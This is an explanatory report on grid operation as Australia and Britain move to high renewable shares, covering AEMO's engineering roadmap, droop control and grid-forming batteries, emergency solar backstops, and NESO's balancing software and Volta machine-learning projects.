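AEMO's *Engineering Roadmap to 100% Renewables* (2022) describes what the eastern grid needs before it can run on renewables alone. The target is "100 per cent instantaneous" renewables, which AEMO measures by dividing renewable output by total generation over half an hour. It uses meter readings for large generators and estimates for rooftop solar.

The measure differs from Ireland's SNSP. Hydroelectric stations count as renewable but are synchronous machines, so the grid could still have a lot of inertia during a half-hour of 100 per cent renewables. Batteries also count as renewable, even if they charged when coal power stations were running.

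AEMO distinguishes the actual share of electricity supplied by renewables from the potential share, which is what they could have supplied in the prevailing weather. In October 2023, the actual share reached a record 72.1 per cent and the potential share a record 99.7 per cent. By December 2025, the actual share was peaking at nearly 80 per cent.

The gap is mostly due to prices. When abundant solar power pushes the market price below the minimum a wind or solar farm's operator will accept, the farm produces less than it could. AEMO attributes 68 per cent of the large-scale wind and solar output lost in 2023 to market responses like this, and most of the rest to network limits. Even if the engineering problems were solved, low prices could therefore still keep the renewable share below 100 per cent.

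The first half-hour on renewables alone may also need a potential renewable share well above 100 per cent. Coal power stations take many hours or even days to restart, so switching them off at noon could leave too little capacity for the evening.

### What has to be ready

AEMO listed conditions to meet before the first attempt. These are the main ones for keeping the grid stable and being able to restart it.

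| Area | What AEMO wants in place | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency and inertia | Frequency response without fossil fuels, and accurate measurements and forecasts of inertia | Estimates leave out inertia from demand, and rooftop solar makes automatic disconnection less effective |
| System strength | Enough without running fossil-fuel generators | Inverters can interact and cause oscillations |
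| Voltage control | Enough reactive power from other equipment | Voltage changes more often with the weather |
| Restoration | Suitably located plant that can restart a dead grid | Coal stations will be off, and nobody can fully control rooftop solar during a restart |
| Visibility | Fast measurements across the grid, and tools to use them | Too few sensors, and limited ability to trace oscillations |

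Voltage control is already partly automated. AEMO mainly uses a program called the VAr Dispatch Scheduler to instruct the equipment that produces and absorbs reactive power. But rooftop solar is adding to the manual work of agreeing how much reactive power flows between the transmission and local networks.

AEMO relaxes its limits through operational trials, a method it adapted from EirGrid. It identifies "hold points", such as a minimum number of synchronous generators, that it should not pass until it is confident in the next step. It phases each new limit into the dispatch constraints and, as in Ireland, can go back to the old one.

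### Progress since 2022

The 2022 roadmap listed 174 actions. By August 2024, AEMO had completed 17 of the 18 it had committed to for the previous financial year and had planned 37 more for the next. The completed work included a study of running Tasmania entirely on inverter-based generation and specifications for grid-forming inverters. This work is necessary, but the number of completed actions is little indication of whether the equipment will arrive in time.

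Equipment is the slower part of the preparation, because many of the replacements for coal power stations' security services take five years or more to approve, buy and install. AEMO expects half of the remaining coal stations to retire within ten years, and stations may start switching off at midday or for whole seasons long before they close. In November 2025, AEMO asked for rule changes to deal with this mismatch. Two industry bodies, the Australian Energy Council and the Clean Energy Council, have jointly requested their own. The Australian Energy Council's *Joint AEC-CEC rule change to enhance system security frameworks* (2026) mentions a further delay to Eraring's closure, which gives Transgrid more time to install its condensers.

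Heynes (2026) reported in *Reliability outlook improves, but Australia's NEM still needs system security investment* that AEMO's outlook for having enough generating capacity improved in 2026, but the grid still needed investment in system security. New capacity doesn't necessarily provide system strength or inertia.

*Mysterious voltage oscillations* (Parkinson, 2026) reports that unexplained voltage oscillations, possibly caused by rooftop or other small-scale solar, may delay plans to run the grid without synchronous generators. Four years earlier, AEMO had listed poorly understood oscillations and a lack of fast sensors among the obstacles. More automation in the control room would not help much until engineers know what is causing the oscillations.

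### A plan for new control room software

In June 2022, AEMO (2022) published a summary of its Operations Technology Roadmap, which sets out the software and skills its control rooms will need by 2030. It developed the roadmap with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation funded by electricity companies.

The project's five workstreams covered AEMO's current tools and its vision for them; the structure of its systems; data and software; buildings and human factors; and the final reports. The team identified 50 gaps and took advice from five other system operators, including ERCOT and EirGrid.

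AEMO argues that its existing tools will not cope. It reported that staff moved some network limits by hand between the system that monitors the grid and the one that runs the market. Different teams kept different models of the same network, and they lacked good models of batteries and rooftop solar. The eastern control rooms could check voltage and whether machines would stay in step, but they had no tools for checking frequency security and little ability to test conditions several hours ahead. AEMO also reported that setting up a study of the future grid could take months.

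These are mainly problems of data and complexity. AEMO also expects events on the grid to become faster. In response, it wants operators to forecast risks and prepare for them further ahead, while automated processes handle more of the work close to real time.

The plan introduces automation gradually. New tools would first forecast voltage and stability problems, then suggest remedies and pass them to the market system. By about 2030, AEMO wants to move "towards automated control actions" for both network constraints and voltage. Software would also study planned outages automatically with human oversight, keep the control room log and look for the causes of events. The summary doesn't specify which control actions would need a person's approval.

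Manual backup is meant to be available at all times. That will be difficult if software has taken over the work because there are too many constraints for people to manage. After a software failure, operators might have to use simpler, more cautious limits and curtail more wind and solar. They would also need regular practice at working without the software, so the plan's proposal to copy every tool into a training simulator is sensible.

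AEMO estimated that the tools would cost between A$11 million and A$43 million a year, with a middle estimate of A$21 million. These figures are based on other operators' planned spending, scaled to Australia's peak demand, and include routine upgrades. They give a rough idea of the budget but don't show how much the new automation would add to it.

### What operators want from AI

AEMO runs the eastern grid from two control rooms, one in New South Wales and one in Queensland, connected by a permanent video link. Each room always has two operators on shift. Those four people oversee a system that, according to Mohammadi's *System security planning in Australia's energy transition*, has 40,000 kilometres of transmission lines and about 11 million customers.

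The study by Goodwin and colleagues at Monash University is part of a CSIRO research programme that followed a 2021 plan by EPRI. The programme's stated aim is for operators to become supervisors of a more automated grid. In earlier stages, researchers studied software that groups related alarms and finds the most similar past event.

For the eye-tracking part of the study, two AEMO staff, an operator with two years' experience and a specialist with five, worked through three training scenarios. Each lasted about an hour, and they covered a routine day, a shortage of reserve in New South Wales and a series of sudden failures. The researchers also spent a day in a live control room, where they could take notes but not record.

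The training scenarios involved 28 programs, and operators used 10 to 12 of them heavily. During the two-and-a-half-minute alarm investigation, the specialist switched 14 times between ten windows. The two participants arranged their screens very differently, so a single fixed layout might not suit everyone. They spent a lot of effort searching for procedures, one of which is about 170 pages long.

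Both participants rated their workload after each scenario. They rated time pressure at 8 and 6 out of 10 for the routine day, and at 8 and 10 for the sudden failures. They still rated their own performance at 8 or higher every time, but such ratings can't show whether the pressure caused mistakes.

In August 2025, the researchers held an online workshop with ten AEMO operators, managers and trainers to discuss future control rooms. The participants wanted AI to support human judgement, not replace it, by helping with specific jobs such as filtering alarms, preparing shift handovers and recommending procedures. At a second workshop, about 60 people from control rooms in several industries made similar requests, asking for recommended actions and automation of routine work.

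Drawing on these discussions, Goodwin and colleagues propose software that opens the right procedure when an alarm sounds, highlights the relevant step and briefly explains its recommendation. The software would be advisory, although one of the study's design principles is to automate by default "where facts are certain". AEMO's plan for automated control actions could also go further than the operators want.

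AEMO staff ranked the proposals and gave high priority to the procedure software and to a training room that matches the live one more closely. The researchers began instead with guidelines for consistent colours and layouts, which the staff considered less important but easier to put into practice.

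## Central control and self-acting devices

AEMO's planned software would act from the control room, but automation can also work elsewhere on the grid. Under central control, an operator gathers measurements, calculates a response and sends out instructions. Engineers can also program self-acting devices in advance to respond to their own measurements. Most grids use both methods, and the delays in each largely determine which tasks it suits.

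### Counting the delays

Suppose a system storing 102 GVA.s loses 1,800 MW. Without any response, frequency falls at 0.44 Hz per second and customers start to lose supply after 2.7 seconds. The table compares a battery that takes its own frequency measurements with central software that takes grid measurements every four seconds, as automatic generation control might. The other delays are illustrative.

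| Step | Battery acting alone | Central software |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 0.2 seconds | 0 to 4 seconds, waiting for the next reading |
| Sending data to the centre | None | 0.2 seconds |
| Computing | Included in measurement | 0.5 seconds |
| Sending the instruction | None | 0.2 seconds |
| Battery starts to respond | 0.3 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Total | 0.5 seconds | 1.2 to 5.2 seconds |
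| Frequency by then | 49.78 Hz | 49.47 Hz at best, below 48.8 Hz at worst |

A response through central control takes 3.2 seconds on average, and by then customers are losing supply. Dedicated sensors and fast links could cut that to under a second, so speed doesn't completely rule out central control. But the response would then depend on every link working in that second.

The control centre has plenty of time to deal with slower problems. The overloaded Swiss line in 2003 could carry the extra current for about 15 minutes, long enough for more than 200 readings at four-second intervals. Central software could use that time to compare remedies across the network, most of which is invisible to a single device.

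### How devices share a load without communicating

A grid-following inverter can measure frequency and adjust its power. A grid-forming inverter with droop control does the reverse: it measures its power and adjusts its frequency. Lu and Ross (2025), in *An Analogy of Frequency Droop Control for Grid-forming Sources*, give the rule as:

f = f_nom − m × (P − P_ref)

Here f_nom is the normal frequency, P is the inverter's output and P_ref is the output it should deliver at normal frequency. The slope, m, is the chosen frequency drop divided by the inverter's rated power, so a larger inverter has a gentler slope.

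The inverter's controller continuously measures output power, smooths the reading and uses the droop rule to calculate a frequency. It then advances its voltage waveform at that frequency. *Experimental Characterisation of Distributed Reactive Power Sharing under Communication-Induced Stress* (2026) describes the last stage, in which voltage and current controllers calculate how to switch the semiconductors to produce the waveform.

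Suppose a 100 MW battery and a 300 MW battery supply a small 50 Hz network, and each is set to lower its frequency by 1 Hz as its output rises from zero to its full rating. Customers switch on another 40 MW. If the small battery picks up too much of this, its frequency drops below the large battery's and its waveform starts to lag. Power flows from the leading waveform towards the lagging one, so the large battery takes on more of the load. Without exchanging any messages, the batteries settle at a shared frequency of 49.9 Hz, with the small one supplying an extra 10 MW and the large one an extra 30 MW.

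Lu and Ross compare this to connected water vessels, which settle at one level even though the wider vessel gains or loses more water. *Distributed Droop-Free Control of Grid-Forming Inverters with Dynamic Line and Load Modeling* (2026) explains that the method works less well for reactive power because voltage differs from place to place, while frequency settles at a common value.

A grid-forming inverter also responds in the first instant after a failure. It keeps its waveform steady while the rest of the grid starts to lag, and the growing difference draws extra power from it before its controller responds. Smoothing the power reading delays the change in the inverter's frequency. *Exploring Converter Control Duality in Microgrids* (2026) shows that this gives the droop equation the same form as the equation for a spinning rotor. Slower smoothing has the same effect as a heavier rotor,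 so operators can set the inverter's inertia in software.

NESO calculates the inertia of such a plant from the extra power it delivers when frequency changes at 1 Hz per second. A plant that delivers 100 MW provides 100 × 50 / 2 = 2,500 megawatt-seconds, or 2.5 GVA.s. The plant must deliver this power without reaching its current limit, so an inverter, unlike a synchronous machine, needs spare current capacity to provide inertia. In a very large disturbance, an inverter can briefly hit its hardware limit and stop holding its voltage steady. NESO has separate performance rules for this case.

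### Grid-forming batteries in service

Britain's first large commercial example is at Blackhillock in Scotland. According to *Experience with commercial stability service provision* (2026), the site's 200 MW first stage has operated since March 2025 and sells inertia and short-circuit current under contract. Copson (2026), presenting the project for its owner, Zenobē, says it can supply two and a half times its contracted short-circuit contribution.

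Three power station units failed on 14 March 2025, providing an early test of grid-forming technology. Zhou puts the loss at about 1,876 MW within 15 seconds. NESO then compared one grid-forming battery's recorded response with a detailed model of the plant and with the equation for an ideal rotor. The comparison is useful because planners rely on those models. But inertia was high that day, so a similar failure at Britain's new minimum inertia level would be a much harder test.

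Australia is building many more of these batteries. Heynes reports that the country's grid-scale battery fleet passed 9,000 MW in the second quarter of 2026, and that 74 per cent of the 33.2 GW in development is grid-forming. Engineers at the 500 MW Liddell battery in New South Wales had to benchmark inverters that regulators and grid operators didn't know well, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Island commissioning to battery oversizing* (2026).

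Energy-Storage.news reported that synchronous condensers and gas plant won contracts in a recent British stability tender, but grid-forming batteries won none. Tender results also depend on price and contract terms, so this is weak evidence about how well the batteries perform.

### What local action leaves undone

Local action is fast, and it continues when communications fail. But droop control shares a load among units by size, regardless of cost. Suppose power from the 100 MW battery costs £50 per megawatt-hour and power from the 300 MW battery costs £80. Meeting the extra 40 MW through droop costs £2,900 an hour. A central dispatcher could take all of it from the cheaper battery for £2,000 an hour.

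The dispatcher does this by changing the setpoints, P_ref, while keeping the droop slopes the same. It has to coordinate the changes, because raising only the small battery's setpoint by 40 MW, with no change in demand, increases that battery's output by just 30 MW and raises frequency by 0.1 Hz. Lowering the other battery's setpoint by 40 MW at the same time gives the intended result. *Droop Control-Based Dispatch of an Islanded Microgrid With Multiple Grid-Forming Sources* develops a method of this kind for networks that combine inverters and synchronous generators.

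Devices that respond only to frequency also act regardless of limits on the lines between them. If a power station fails in the north, batteries in the south may respond at full power and overload the line connecting the two. AEMO's *2025 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2025) lists the response of inverter-based resources to distant frequency events among its four priority risks. The operator can reduce this risk beforehand by leaving spare capacity on the line or spreading the response across regions.

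Accountability is another argument for central control. A control room instruction has a time, a sender and a stated purpose, which investigators can examine afterwards. Responsibility for a device's factory setting is harder to trace because the manufacturer, the installer, the owner and whoever wrote the standard may all be involved.

### Limits from the centre, action at the device

A compromise is for the centre to set limits and let devices act on their own within them. Australian distribution companies are introducing such limits for homes. Called dynamic operating envelopes, they restrict exports and imports and change over time. In the system developed by SA Power Networks, South Australia's distribution company, the limits can change every one or five minutes, according to a commentary in RenewEconomy.

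Suppose 20 homes share a transformer that can safely take 60 kilowatts (kW) of exports at the worst time of year and 200 kW at most other times. A fixed limit has to suit the worst case, so each home may export only 3 kW. An envelope can allow 10 kW and drop to 3 kW when necessary. IEEFA's *How rapid implementation of flexible exports could maximise rooftop solar* (2024) cites modelling by SA Power Networks in which the limit falls below 10 kW only 2 per cent of the time, or about 175 hours a year. In Victoria, Powercor began offering flexible limits on 1 July 2026 to customers who otherwise could not export at all (Powercor, *Flexible exports is coming*, 2026).

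Envelopes allow a virtual power plant to operate, in which a company coordinates many small batteries and solar systems and trades their combined output. That company decides when to charge and discharge the batteries, the distribution company limits the flow at each home, and each inverter still follows its own voltage and frequency settings.

An inverter may then receive conflicting instructions. The Market Active Solar trial in South Australia is studying this with 100 customers of the retailer Engie, who are paid when it curtails their solar exports, according to RenewEconomy's *Flexible payments versus sun tax*. SA Power Networks' *MAS Trial Report* (2026) says the retailer occasionally curtails solar when wholesale prices are negative, and that engineers developed ways for the retailer's system to work with the distributor's envelope. The obvious rule is for the inverter to obey the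 lower export limit.

Devices also need a rule for when the connection fails, usually a fallback export limit stored in the inverter. But if a server fault cut communication with 100,000 homes exporting 5 kW each, and they all fell back to 1.5 kW at once, the grid would lose 350 MW. Staggering the change would give other generators time to make up the difference.

### Australia's emergency backstop

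When there is too much rooftop solar, AEMO's last resort is an emergency backstop, an order to reduce the output of small generators. AEMO instructs the transmission company, which passes the instruction to the distribution company. The distribution company reaches many of the homes through agents or manufacturers' servers.

South Australia first used it on 14 March 2021. In November 2022, after a storm cut the state off from the rest of the eastern grid, SA Power Networks curtailed rooftop solar on six days, for four to nine hours a day and by up to about 410 MW. On 15 February 2024, it curtailed 51 MW, of which only 5 MW came from small systems, according to AEMO's *Managing Minimum System Load (MSL)*. The other 46 MW came from larger installations that the company controls directly.

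AEMO's *Learnings from industry implementation of emergency backstop mechanisms for distributed resources* (2025) reports that two or three years after an internet-based scheme begins, about 70 to 80 per cent of sites are correctly installed. Of those, 70 to 85 per cent respond when an operator activates them on a large scale, so only about 50 to 68 per cent of the devices that should respond may do so. To be confident of removing 300 MW, an operator would need about 600 MW of generation enrolled.

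AEMO wants a response within about 60 minutes, but devices using four manufacturers' systems responded one to three hours late, and some took up to six hours. Even a 60-minute response would be too slow to help with a sudden failure, but it suits a surplus that forecasters can see building up during a sunny morning.

South Australia also has a cruder method. Distribution companies deliberately raise the local voltage, and solar inverters are set to cut their output in response, so nobody has to send a message to each home. AEMO says this was crucial to keeping the state's grid secure on two occasions. Companies first have to check that the higher voltage won't damage customers' equipment.

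Regular tests can find faulty connections before an emergency. On 25 August 2026, SA Power Networks tested about 100,000 solar systems, curtailing each for less than an hour. It expected customers to lose 1.5 kilowatt-hours on average and planned to follow up with agents and manufacturers about systems that responded slowly or not at all (SA Power Networks' *Have you noticed a short disruption to your solar today?*). New South Wales is phasing in its own requirements from November 2026, according to Endeavour Energy's *Solar retailers register all new and upgrading systems up to 200 kW*.

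How often operators will need the backstop is hard to predict. AEMC's *Minimum system load governance and market arrangements* (2026) cites projections to 2031 in which demand is too low to keep the system secure on anywhere from zero to 135 days a year in South Australia and zero to 53 in Victoria. Much depends on how many households buy batteries and whether anyone coordinates them. At the high end, operators would routinely use a measure meant as a last resort, which strengthens the case for paying battery owners and other customers to use more power instead. The Clean Energy Council has proposed a market for this.

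### When a whole fleet fails

Local devices that share a design may not act independently. In 2021, solar farms up to 200 miles from a fault near Odessa, Texas, cut their output (NERC's *May/June 2021 Odessa Disturbance*). It happened again in 2022. ERCOT's *Odessa 2 Update* (2022) attributes 1,115 MW of the second loss to protection in one manufacturer's inverters: 435 MW to excess current, 385 MW to a sudden jump in the timing of the voltage waveform, and 295 MW to high voltage.

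The inverters disconnected if the waveform jumped by more than 15 degrees, which is about 0.7 milliseconds at 60 Hz. This protection has the same purpose as Britain's loss-of-mains relays and is mainly for local networks. Neither the transmission grid nor the inverters needed it, but a product certification standard required it. The manufacturer recommended raising the threshold to 35 degrees or switching the protection off, but each plant's owner had to request the change.

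No control room could have intervened in time. A central record of settings and the authority to change bad ones could have helped after the first event. Better testing would also help. CSIRO's *Stage 5 Interim report AR PST Topic 9 1* points out that standards mainly test inverters with disturbances that start as the voltage crosses zero, although inverters may behave differently at other points in the cycle.

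Devices can also work as designed and still disturb one another. A grid-following inverter tracks a voltage that its own current affects, particularly where the grid is weak. If it reacts too strongly, each correction changes the voltage it is tracking, and nearby inverters react to that change too. This can cause a growing oscillation.

Central control can make an oscillation worse if its instructions arrive late. In the slower of the two Iberian oscillations, power took about five seconds to swing back and forth. A correction delayed by 2.5 seconds would arrive when the swing had reversed, and would reinforce it. Fast local controls can damp oscillations more reliably, provided engineers have tested them together. NESO expects grid-forming plants to show that they provide suitable damping.

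Remote connections let manufacturers repair faults across a whole fleet of inverters, but they can also spread a bad update or give an attacker access to the fleet. Losing 360,000 inverters that were each exporting 5 kW would remove 1,800 MW of supply, equal to the largest single loss British planners allow for. Manufacturers can limit the damage from a faulty update by trying it on a small group first, but an attacker would have no reason to do this. AEMO regards simple signalling devices that switch off an inverter as likely to be more robust and secure than internet-based control, although they also need correct installation.

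### Settings as operating decisions

A control room may have no practical way to change a device's behaviour the same day. In Britain, the owner of a battery that can work in both grid-following and grid-forming modes cannot switch freely between them, because NESO requires separate compliance tests for each mode and advance notice of a change. A control room operator who needs more grid-forming support at short notice must therefore get it from plants already approved and running in that mode, or start a synchronous machine.

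Engineers and manufacturers make many of the decisions that matter in the first second of a failure months or years in advance, when they choose droop slopes, current limits and protection thresholds. Operators need to know these settings, including any changes made after installation, because their simulations and limits depend on them. AEMO lists inverter software updates among the possible reasons why correctly installed solar systems later failed to respond to the backstop. It also found that no regulation required manufacturers to keep their servers reliable, even though the operator now depends on those servers in an emergency.

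## Britain's growing number of dispatch instructions and its new balancing software

In 2019, National Grid ESO (now NESO) set out to run Britain's transmission network without fossil fuels for short periods by 2025, whenever there was enough zero-carbon generation and other conditions allowed. Without large gas power stations, engineers have to instruct many more units and get inertia and voltage support elsewhere. This is one reason NESO is replacing its dispatch software.

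### The zero-carbon ambition

The original measure was:

zero-carbon share = zero-carbon generation on the transmission network / all generation on the transmission network

Wind, solar, hydro, pumped storage, nuclear and batteries count as zero-carbon. The measure excludes interconnectors and small generators on local networks from both the numerator and the denominator. In 2025, NESO revised the measure to match the government's definition of clean power. It now counts biomass as clean and leaves out combined heat and power stations, which mainly heat industrial sites.

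The revision makes a high score easier to reach. Suppose generators on the transmission network produce 20,000 MW: 18,000 MW from sources on the original list, 1,000 MW from biomass, 600 MW from ordinary gas stations and 400 MW from combined heat and power. For the same power stations, the original measure gives 90 per cent and the new one gives 19,000 / 19,600, or 97 per cent.

The network reached 97.7 per cent on 1 April 2025 and 98.8 per cent between 15:30 and 16:00 on 22 April 2026, according to NESO's *Britain’s electricity system breaks zero-carbon record, as gas reaches historic low*. The two records may not use the same definition, because NESO has called the first figure both "zero-carbon" and "clean power". NESO narrowly missed the 2025 deadline on either definition.

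The government wants such conditions to be normal by 2030. In its analysis for that year, NESO assumes that gas power stations without carbon capture will produce less than 5 per cent of Britain's electricity, and almost none of that to maintain voltage, stability or frequency.

### Counting the instructions

The table shows how many instructions it takes to change output by 1,000 MW, assuming that an engineer needs 15 seconds for each.

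| Size of each unit | Instructions | Time to send them one by one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 2 | 30 seconds |
| 50 MW | 20 | 5 minutes |
| 5 MW | 200 | 50 minutes |

If each instruction lasts half an hour, the first ones in the bottom row expire before the engineer has sent the rest.

Just over 20 years ago, the control room could balance the grid with fewer than 100 decisions a day. By December 2024, it had taken over 10,000 balancing actions in a single day, or about one every nine seconds, according to NESO's *Preparing the way for Clean Power by 2030*. The number of actions rose by almost 50 per cent in 2024.

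These figures exaggerate the growth in mental work because one decision can lead to many actions. An engineer who decides to raise output by 1,000 MW, for example, may need 200 actions to do it. In December 2023, NESO also introduced software for sending instructions in bulk, which made it practical to use many small units. The software may therefore have caused part of the increase in 2024.

Balancing costs hardly changed in 2024, which NESO presents as a success given the extra actions. In 2025 they rose from £2.5 billion to £2.99 billion. NESO attributes about 60 per cent of the total to limits on how much power the lines can carry without overheating.

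The Energy Networks Association, which represents Britain's network companies, estimates that proposed market reforms would bring about 7,000 generators on local networks into the scope of the Balancing Mechanism, compared with about 200 today (ENA, 2026). Some of the 7,000 have not been built yet.

### A windy weekend in October 2025

Sending many instructions is tedious, and choosing them can be hard. In March 2026, NESO argued that growing complexity could start to affect "both the speed and consistency of decision making". If engineers take ten minutes longer than necessary to release 500 MW of curtailed wind, the delay costs about £13,000 at the prices NESO assumes for replacing wind with gas. Two engineers with the same information might also choose different units, which is hard to justify to the owners of the units they left out.

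NESO's *Balancing Programme Event* (2025) describes a demanding day, Sunday 19 October 2025, when forecasters expected about 19,000 MW of wind and four constraints were active in and around Scotland. Engineers had begun adjusting generators on the Friday afternoon and wind farms on the Saturday. For most of Sunday they held wind output down by 3,000 to 4,000 MW and brought on 2,000 to 3,000 MW elsewhere. The last constraint actions ended at lunchtime on Tuesday.

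Some of these constraints are nested, with one area inside another. Suppose the inner area has to export 500 MW less and the outer area 800 MW less. A cut of 500 MW in the inner area counts towards both, so the engineer has to cut only another 300 MW, anywhere in the outer area. Dealing with each constraint separately would mean cutting 1,300 MW instead of 800. The engineer must also replace the lost power from somewhere that doesn't make another constraint worse. Engineers typically monitor 30 to 40 constraints, of which up to ten are active at once.

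For long events like this one, engineers issue most of the volume in half-hour instructions. They stagger the end times so that a large block of wind doesn't return all at once, and use shorter instructions to follow changes in the weather. If 70 wind farms each cut 50 MW, renewing the cuts every half-hour for a day takes 3,360 instructions. Nearly all of them repeat an earlier decision, so software can take over this work without much judgement.

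NESO has also added people. An extra engineer now works on battery dispatch around the clock.

### The Open Balancing Platform

The bulk dispatch software of December 2023 was the first part of the Open Balancing Platform, which is gradually replacing older programs. These include SPICE for scheduling, SORT and VERGIL for dispatch, and a program for units that sell services outside the Balancing Mechanism. NESO has already finished moving work from another, the Electricity Balancing System. Once the new platform could instruct units inside and outside the Balancing Mechanism, engineers could compare their prices in one list.

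In bulk dispatch, the engineer specifies how much more or less power the grid needs. An optimiser searches for the cheapest combination of available batteries and small units that meets this need, and prepares an instruction for each one selected. The engineer then sends all the instructions together. In one example from NESO, this took seven clicks, compared with 600 in the older software.

A faster version followed in March 2024. It finds a set of batteries in under ten seconds, for times when frequency needs correcting immediately. This could help in a case like NESO's low-inertia simulation, in which the control room had less than a minute to instruct reserve. Most of that time would be left for the engineer to notice the problem and for the batteries to respond.

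Since October 2025, engineers have also been able to select units from a list in price order until they have enough volume, and the software then creates and sends the instructions. This gives engineers more control over individual units than the optimiser does.

Bulk dispatch is an advisory tool, because a person decides the volume and triggers the batch. But an engineer who sends 200 instructions at once can't examine each one. Engineers supervise the total, and for the individual instructions they rely on the software and on the data that owners submit. Bulk dispatch also depends on having units left to instruct, which was the difficulty on the evening of 23 June 2026.

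It is hard to tell how much the software has improved dispatch. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports that the average skip rate for batteries, the share of cheaper volume that engineers passed over, fell from 49 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 38 per cent a year later. The battery desk and changes to NESO's markets may also have contributed to the fall.

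### Optimising around a constraint

An optimiser that didn't account for constraints could make them worse. Suppose the grid needs another 100 MW for half an hour, and four 50 MW batteries are available. Batteries A and B, at £70 and £75 per megawatt-hour, are in an area that can export only another 60 MW. Batteries C and D, at £90 and £100, are elsewhere.

| Rule | Units chosen | Cost | Within the limit? |
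|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the constraint | A 50 MW, B 50 MW | £3,625 | No |
| Exclude every unit in the area | C 50 MW, D 50 MW | £4,750 | Yes |
| Exclude only what exceeds the limit | A 50 MW, B 10 MW, C 40 MW | £3,925 | Yes |

At first the platform used the second rule, which was secure but wasteful. During 2025, NESO replaced it with the third. The software now removes only the capacity that would breach the limit, starting with the most expensive, and updates the calculation every five minutes.

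This stops the optimiser from making a constraint worse, but engineers also need to relieve constraints that are already active. NESO has developed "optimisation within a constraint" for this purpose. The engineer enters the limit or the margin to keep below it and selects the units involved. The optimiser then returns instructions, which the engineer can send with one click.

A price list can show which unit is cheapest now, but the optimiser also accounts for how prices and technical limits change over time. Suppose a 50 MW cut has to last two hours. One wind farm charges £40 per megawatt-hour for the first half-hour and £90 after that, while another charges £60 throughout. Using only the first wind farm costs £7,750, using only the second costs £6,000, and switching from the first to the second after half an hour costs £5,500. An engineer could work this out for two wind farms, but not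 for 50 with different notice periods and minimum outputs.

In November 2025, NESO rescheduled this tool's release for January to April 2026 to allow more testing. It later moved the release again, to between April and June, so that engineers could finish observing a related tool, the National Dispatch Optimiser (*Balancing Programme Webinar*, 2026). Every five minutes, the optimiser calculates a national plan for energy and the older frequency response from large generators, within the network's limits. In March 2026, NESO was running the optimiser in parallel with the older program it is meant to replace. Engineers receive its results as advice, grouped by the zones NESO uses to divide up dispatch work.

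### The plan to 2028

NESO's main milestones for its new software are below. The dates come from its plan for the two financial years to March 2028.

| Planned date | Change |
|---|---|
| January to March 2027 | The platform takes over all scheduling and dispatch, and receives updated constraint limits from the network control system |
| April to June 2027 | Software optimises which units to start, hours ahead |
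| July to September 2027 | The control room shares work between desks according to workload instead of fixed zones |
| October to December 2027 | The platform co-optimises energy with response, inertia, reserve and constraint actions; NESO shuts down the last of the old software |
| January to March 2028 | Engineers can send emergency instructions to interconnectors through the platform |

NESO expects to spend £76.9 million on the platform over the two years, and another £12.8 million keeping the old software reliable until it can be retired. NESO estimates the benefits at £66 million a year from bulk dispatch of batteries and small units, and another £46 million from choosing units from the price list. If both figures are right and don't overlap, the benefits cover the cost within a year. But the combined £112 million is less than 4 per cent of balancing costs in 2025, so a change in the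 weather or a delayed power line could easily mask the savings in the annual total.

The most obvious risk is delay. Before any countermeasures, NESO scores the risk of missing the full migration date at 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact, in a list where the highest score is 5. It is moving old functions and adding new ones at the same time, and needs engineers to test the changes while they run the grid. It also lists the risk that new units will join faster than expected and slow the software down. NESO's *Digitalisation Strategy & Action Plan* (2026), published in June, keeps the same milestones and commits NESO to a progress update in December.

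A platform failure becomes more serious as engineers rely on the platform more. The first version ran in a single data centre and needed planned outages, during which engineers gave instructions by telephone. At a minute per call, one person would need more than three hours to instruct 200 small units, so engineers call a few large ones instead. NESO estimated that each two-hour outage cost £700,000. In November 2025, NESO moved the platform to several data centres, which removes the need for planned outages. NESO is also adapting its backup program to work with both the old and new software during the changeover.

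### Volta and the 47-step schedule

Bulk dispatch helps in the last minutes before power flows. Between four and 24 hours ahead, engineers make the harder choices about which power stations to start, and they still do this largely by hand. NESO's *Volta* (2025) counts 47 steps in the process, which draws on data from several sources and depends heavily on the engineers' expertise.

Much of the work is margin analysis, which checks whether enough capacity will be available. Suppose power stations can supply 42,000 MW at the evening peak, but constraints make 1,000 MW of this unusable. Demand of 38,000 MW and a reserve of 2,500 MW leave a margin of 500 MW. If the demand forecast then rises by 800 MW, the plan is 300 MW short. The engineer can start another gas station, but that may affect a constraint, the system's inertia and how much wind power it can use, so the engineer has to repeat several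 checks. Forecasts and owners' plans change all day, so the engineers keep revising the schedule.

Volta is NESO's programme to bring machine learning and better optimisation into this work. It began in 2021 with researchers from the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind. One of its projects is the Advanced Scheduling Adviser, which NESO began developing with the company Faculty AI in May 2025. The project has a budget of £1 million over ten months. The adviser is meant to recommend which units to run at each important point in the next four to 24 hours, such as the evening peak, and to explain why. Engineers can change its assumptions and ask for new recommendations.

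The project's first version used historical data, and NESO acknowledged at the start that the technology might not be feasible. The project's success criteria require the software to produce recommendations and explanations, but not to schedule better than engineers do. NESO also planned to develop measures for comparing schedules and to carry out a cost-benefit analysis. The results of that work matter more than whether the project meets its formal criteria, because the software could explain its recommendations clearly and still recommend poor schedules.

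Before engineers rely on the adviser, NESO intends to test it by shadow running, in which the software receives live data and makes recommendations but engineers still schedule the grid themselves. The roadmap in Ahmadi's *Volta programme* includes this stage for both the adviser and a tool that predicts demand in real time.

Shadow running is a good way to find bad data and impractical advice without endangering the grid, but it is less good at showing that a cheaper schedule is safe. If the advisory software recommends running one fewer gas-fired power station and the day passes without a failure, the station may seem unnecessary, even though it might have been essential if an interconnector had tripped. For a fair comparison, NESO would need to simulate failures under both schedules, including failures that didn't happen during the trial.

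One machine-learning tool, Dynamic Reserve Setting, is already in use. It recommends how much reserve to hold based on wind, demand and other conditions, and replaces fixed levels for summer and winter. NESO expects it to save £29 million a year. Its task is narrower than scheduling, and engineers can later check each recommendation against the reserve they actually needed.

### The Grand Optimiser and the fallback

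Volta's most ambitious project is the Grand Optimiser, which NESO is designing with Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab, X. According to NESO's *The Volta programme*, the Grand Optimiser will define how separate optimisers for energy, reserve and other services work together. The first deliverables are an overall design, a plan for connecting it to NESO's other systems, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the screens. NESO plans to first deploy working software between January and March 2028.

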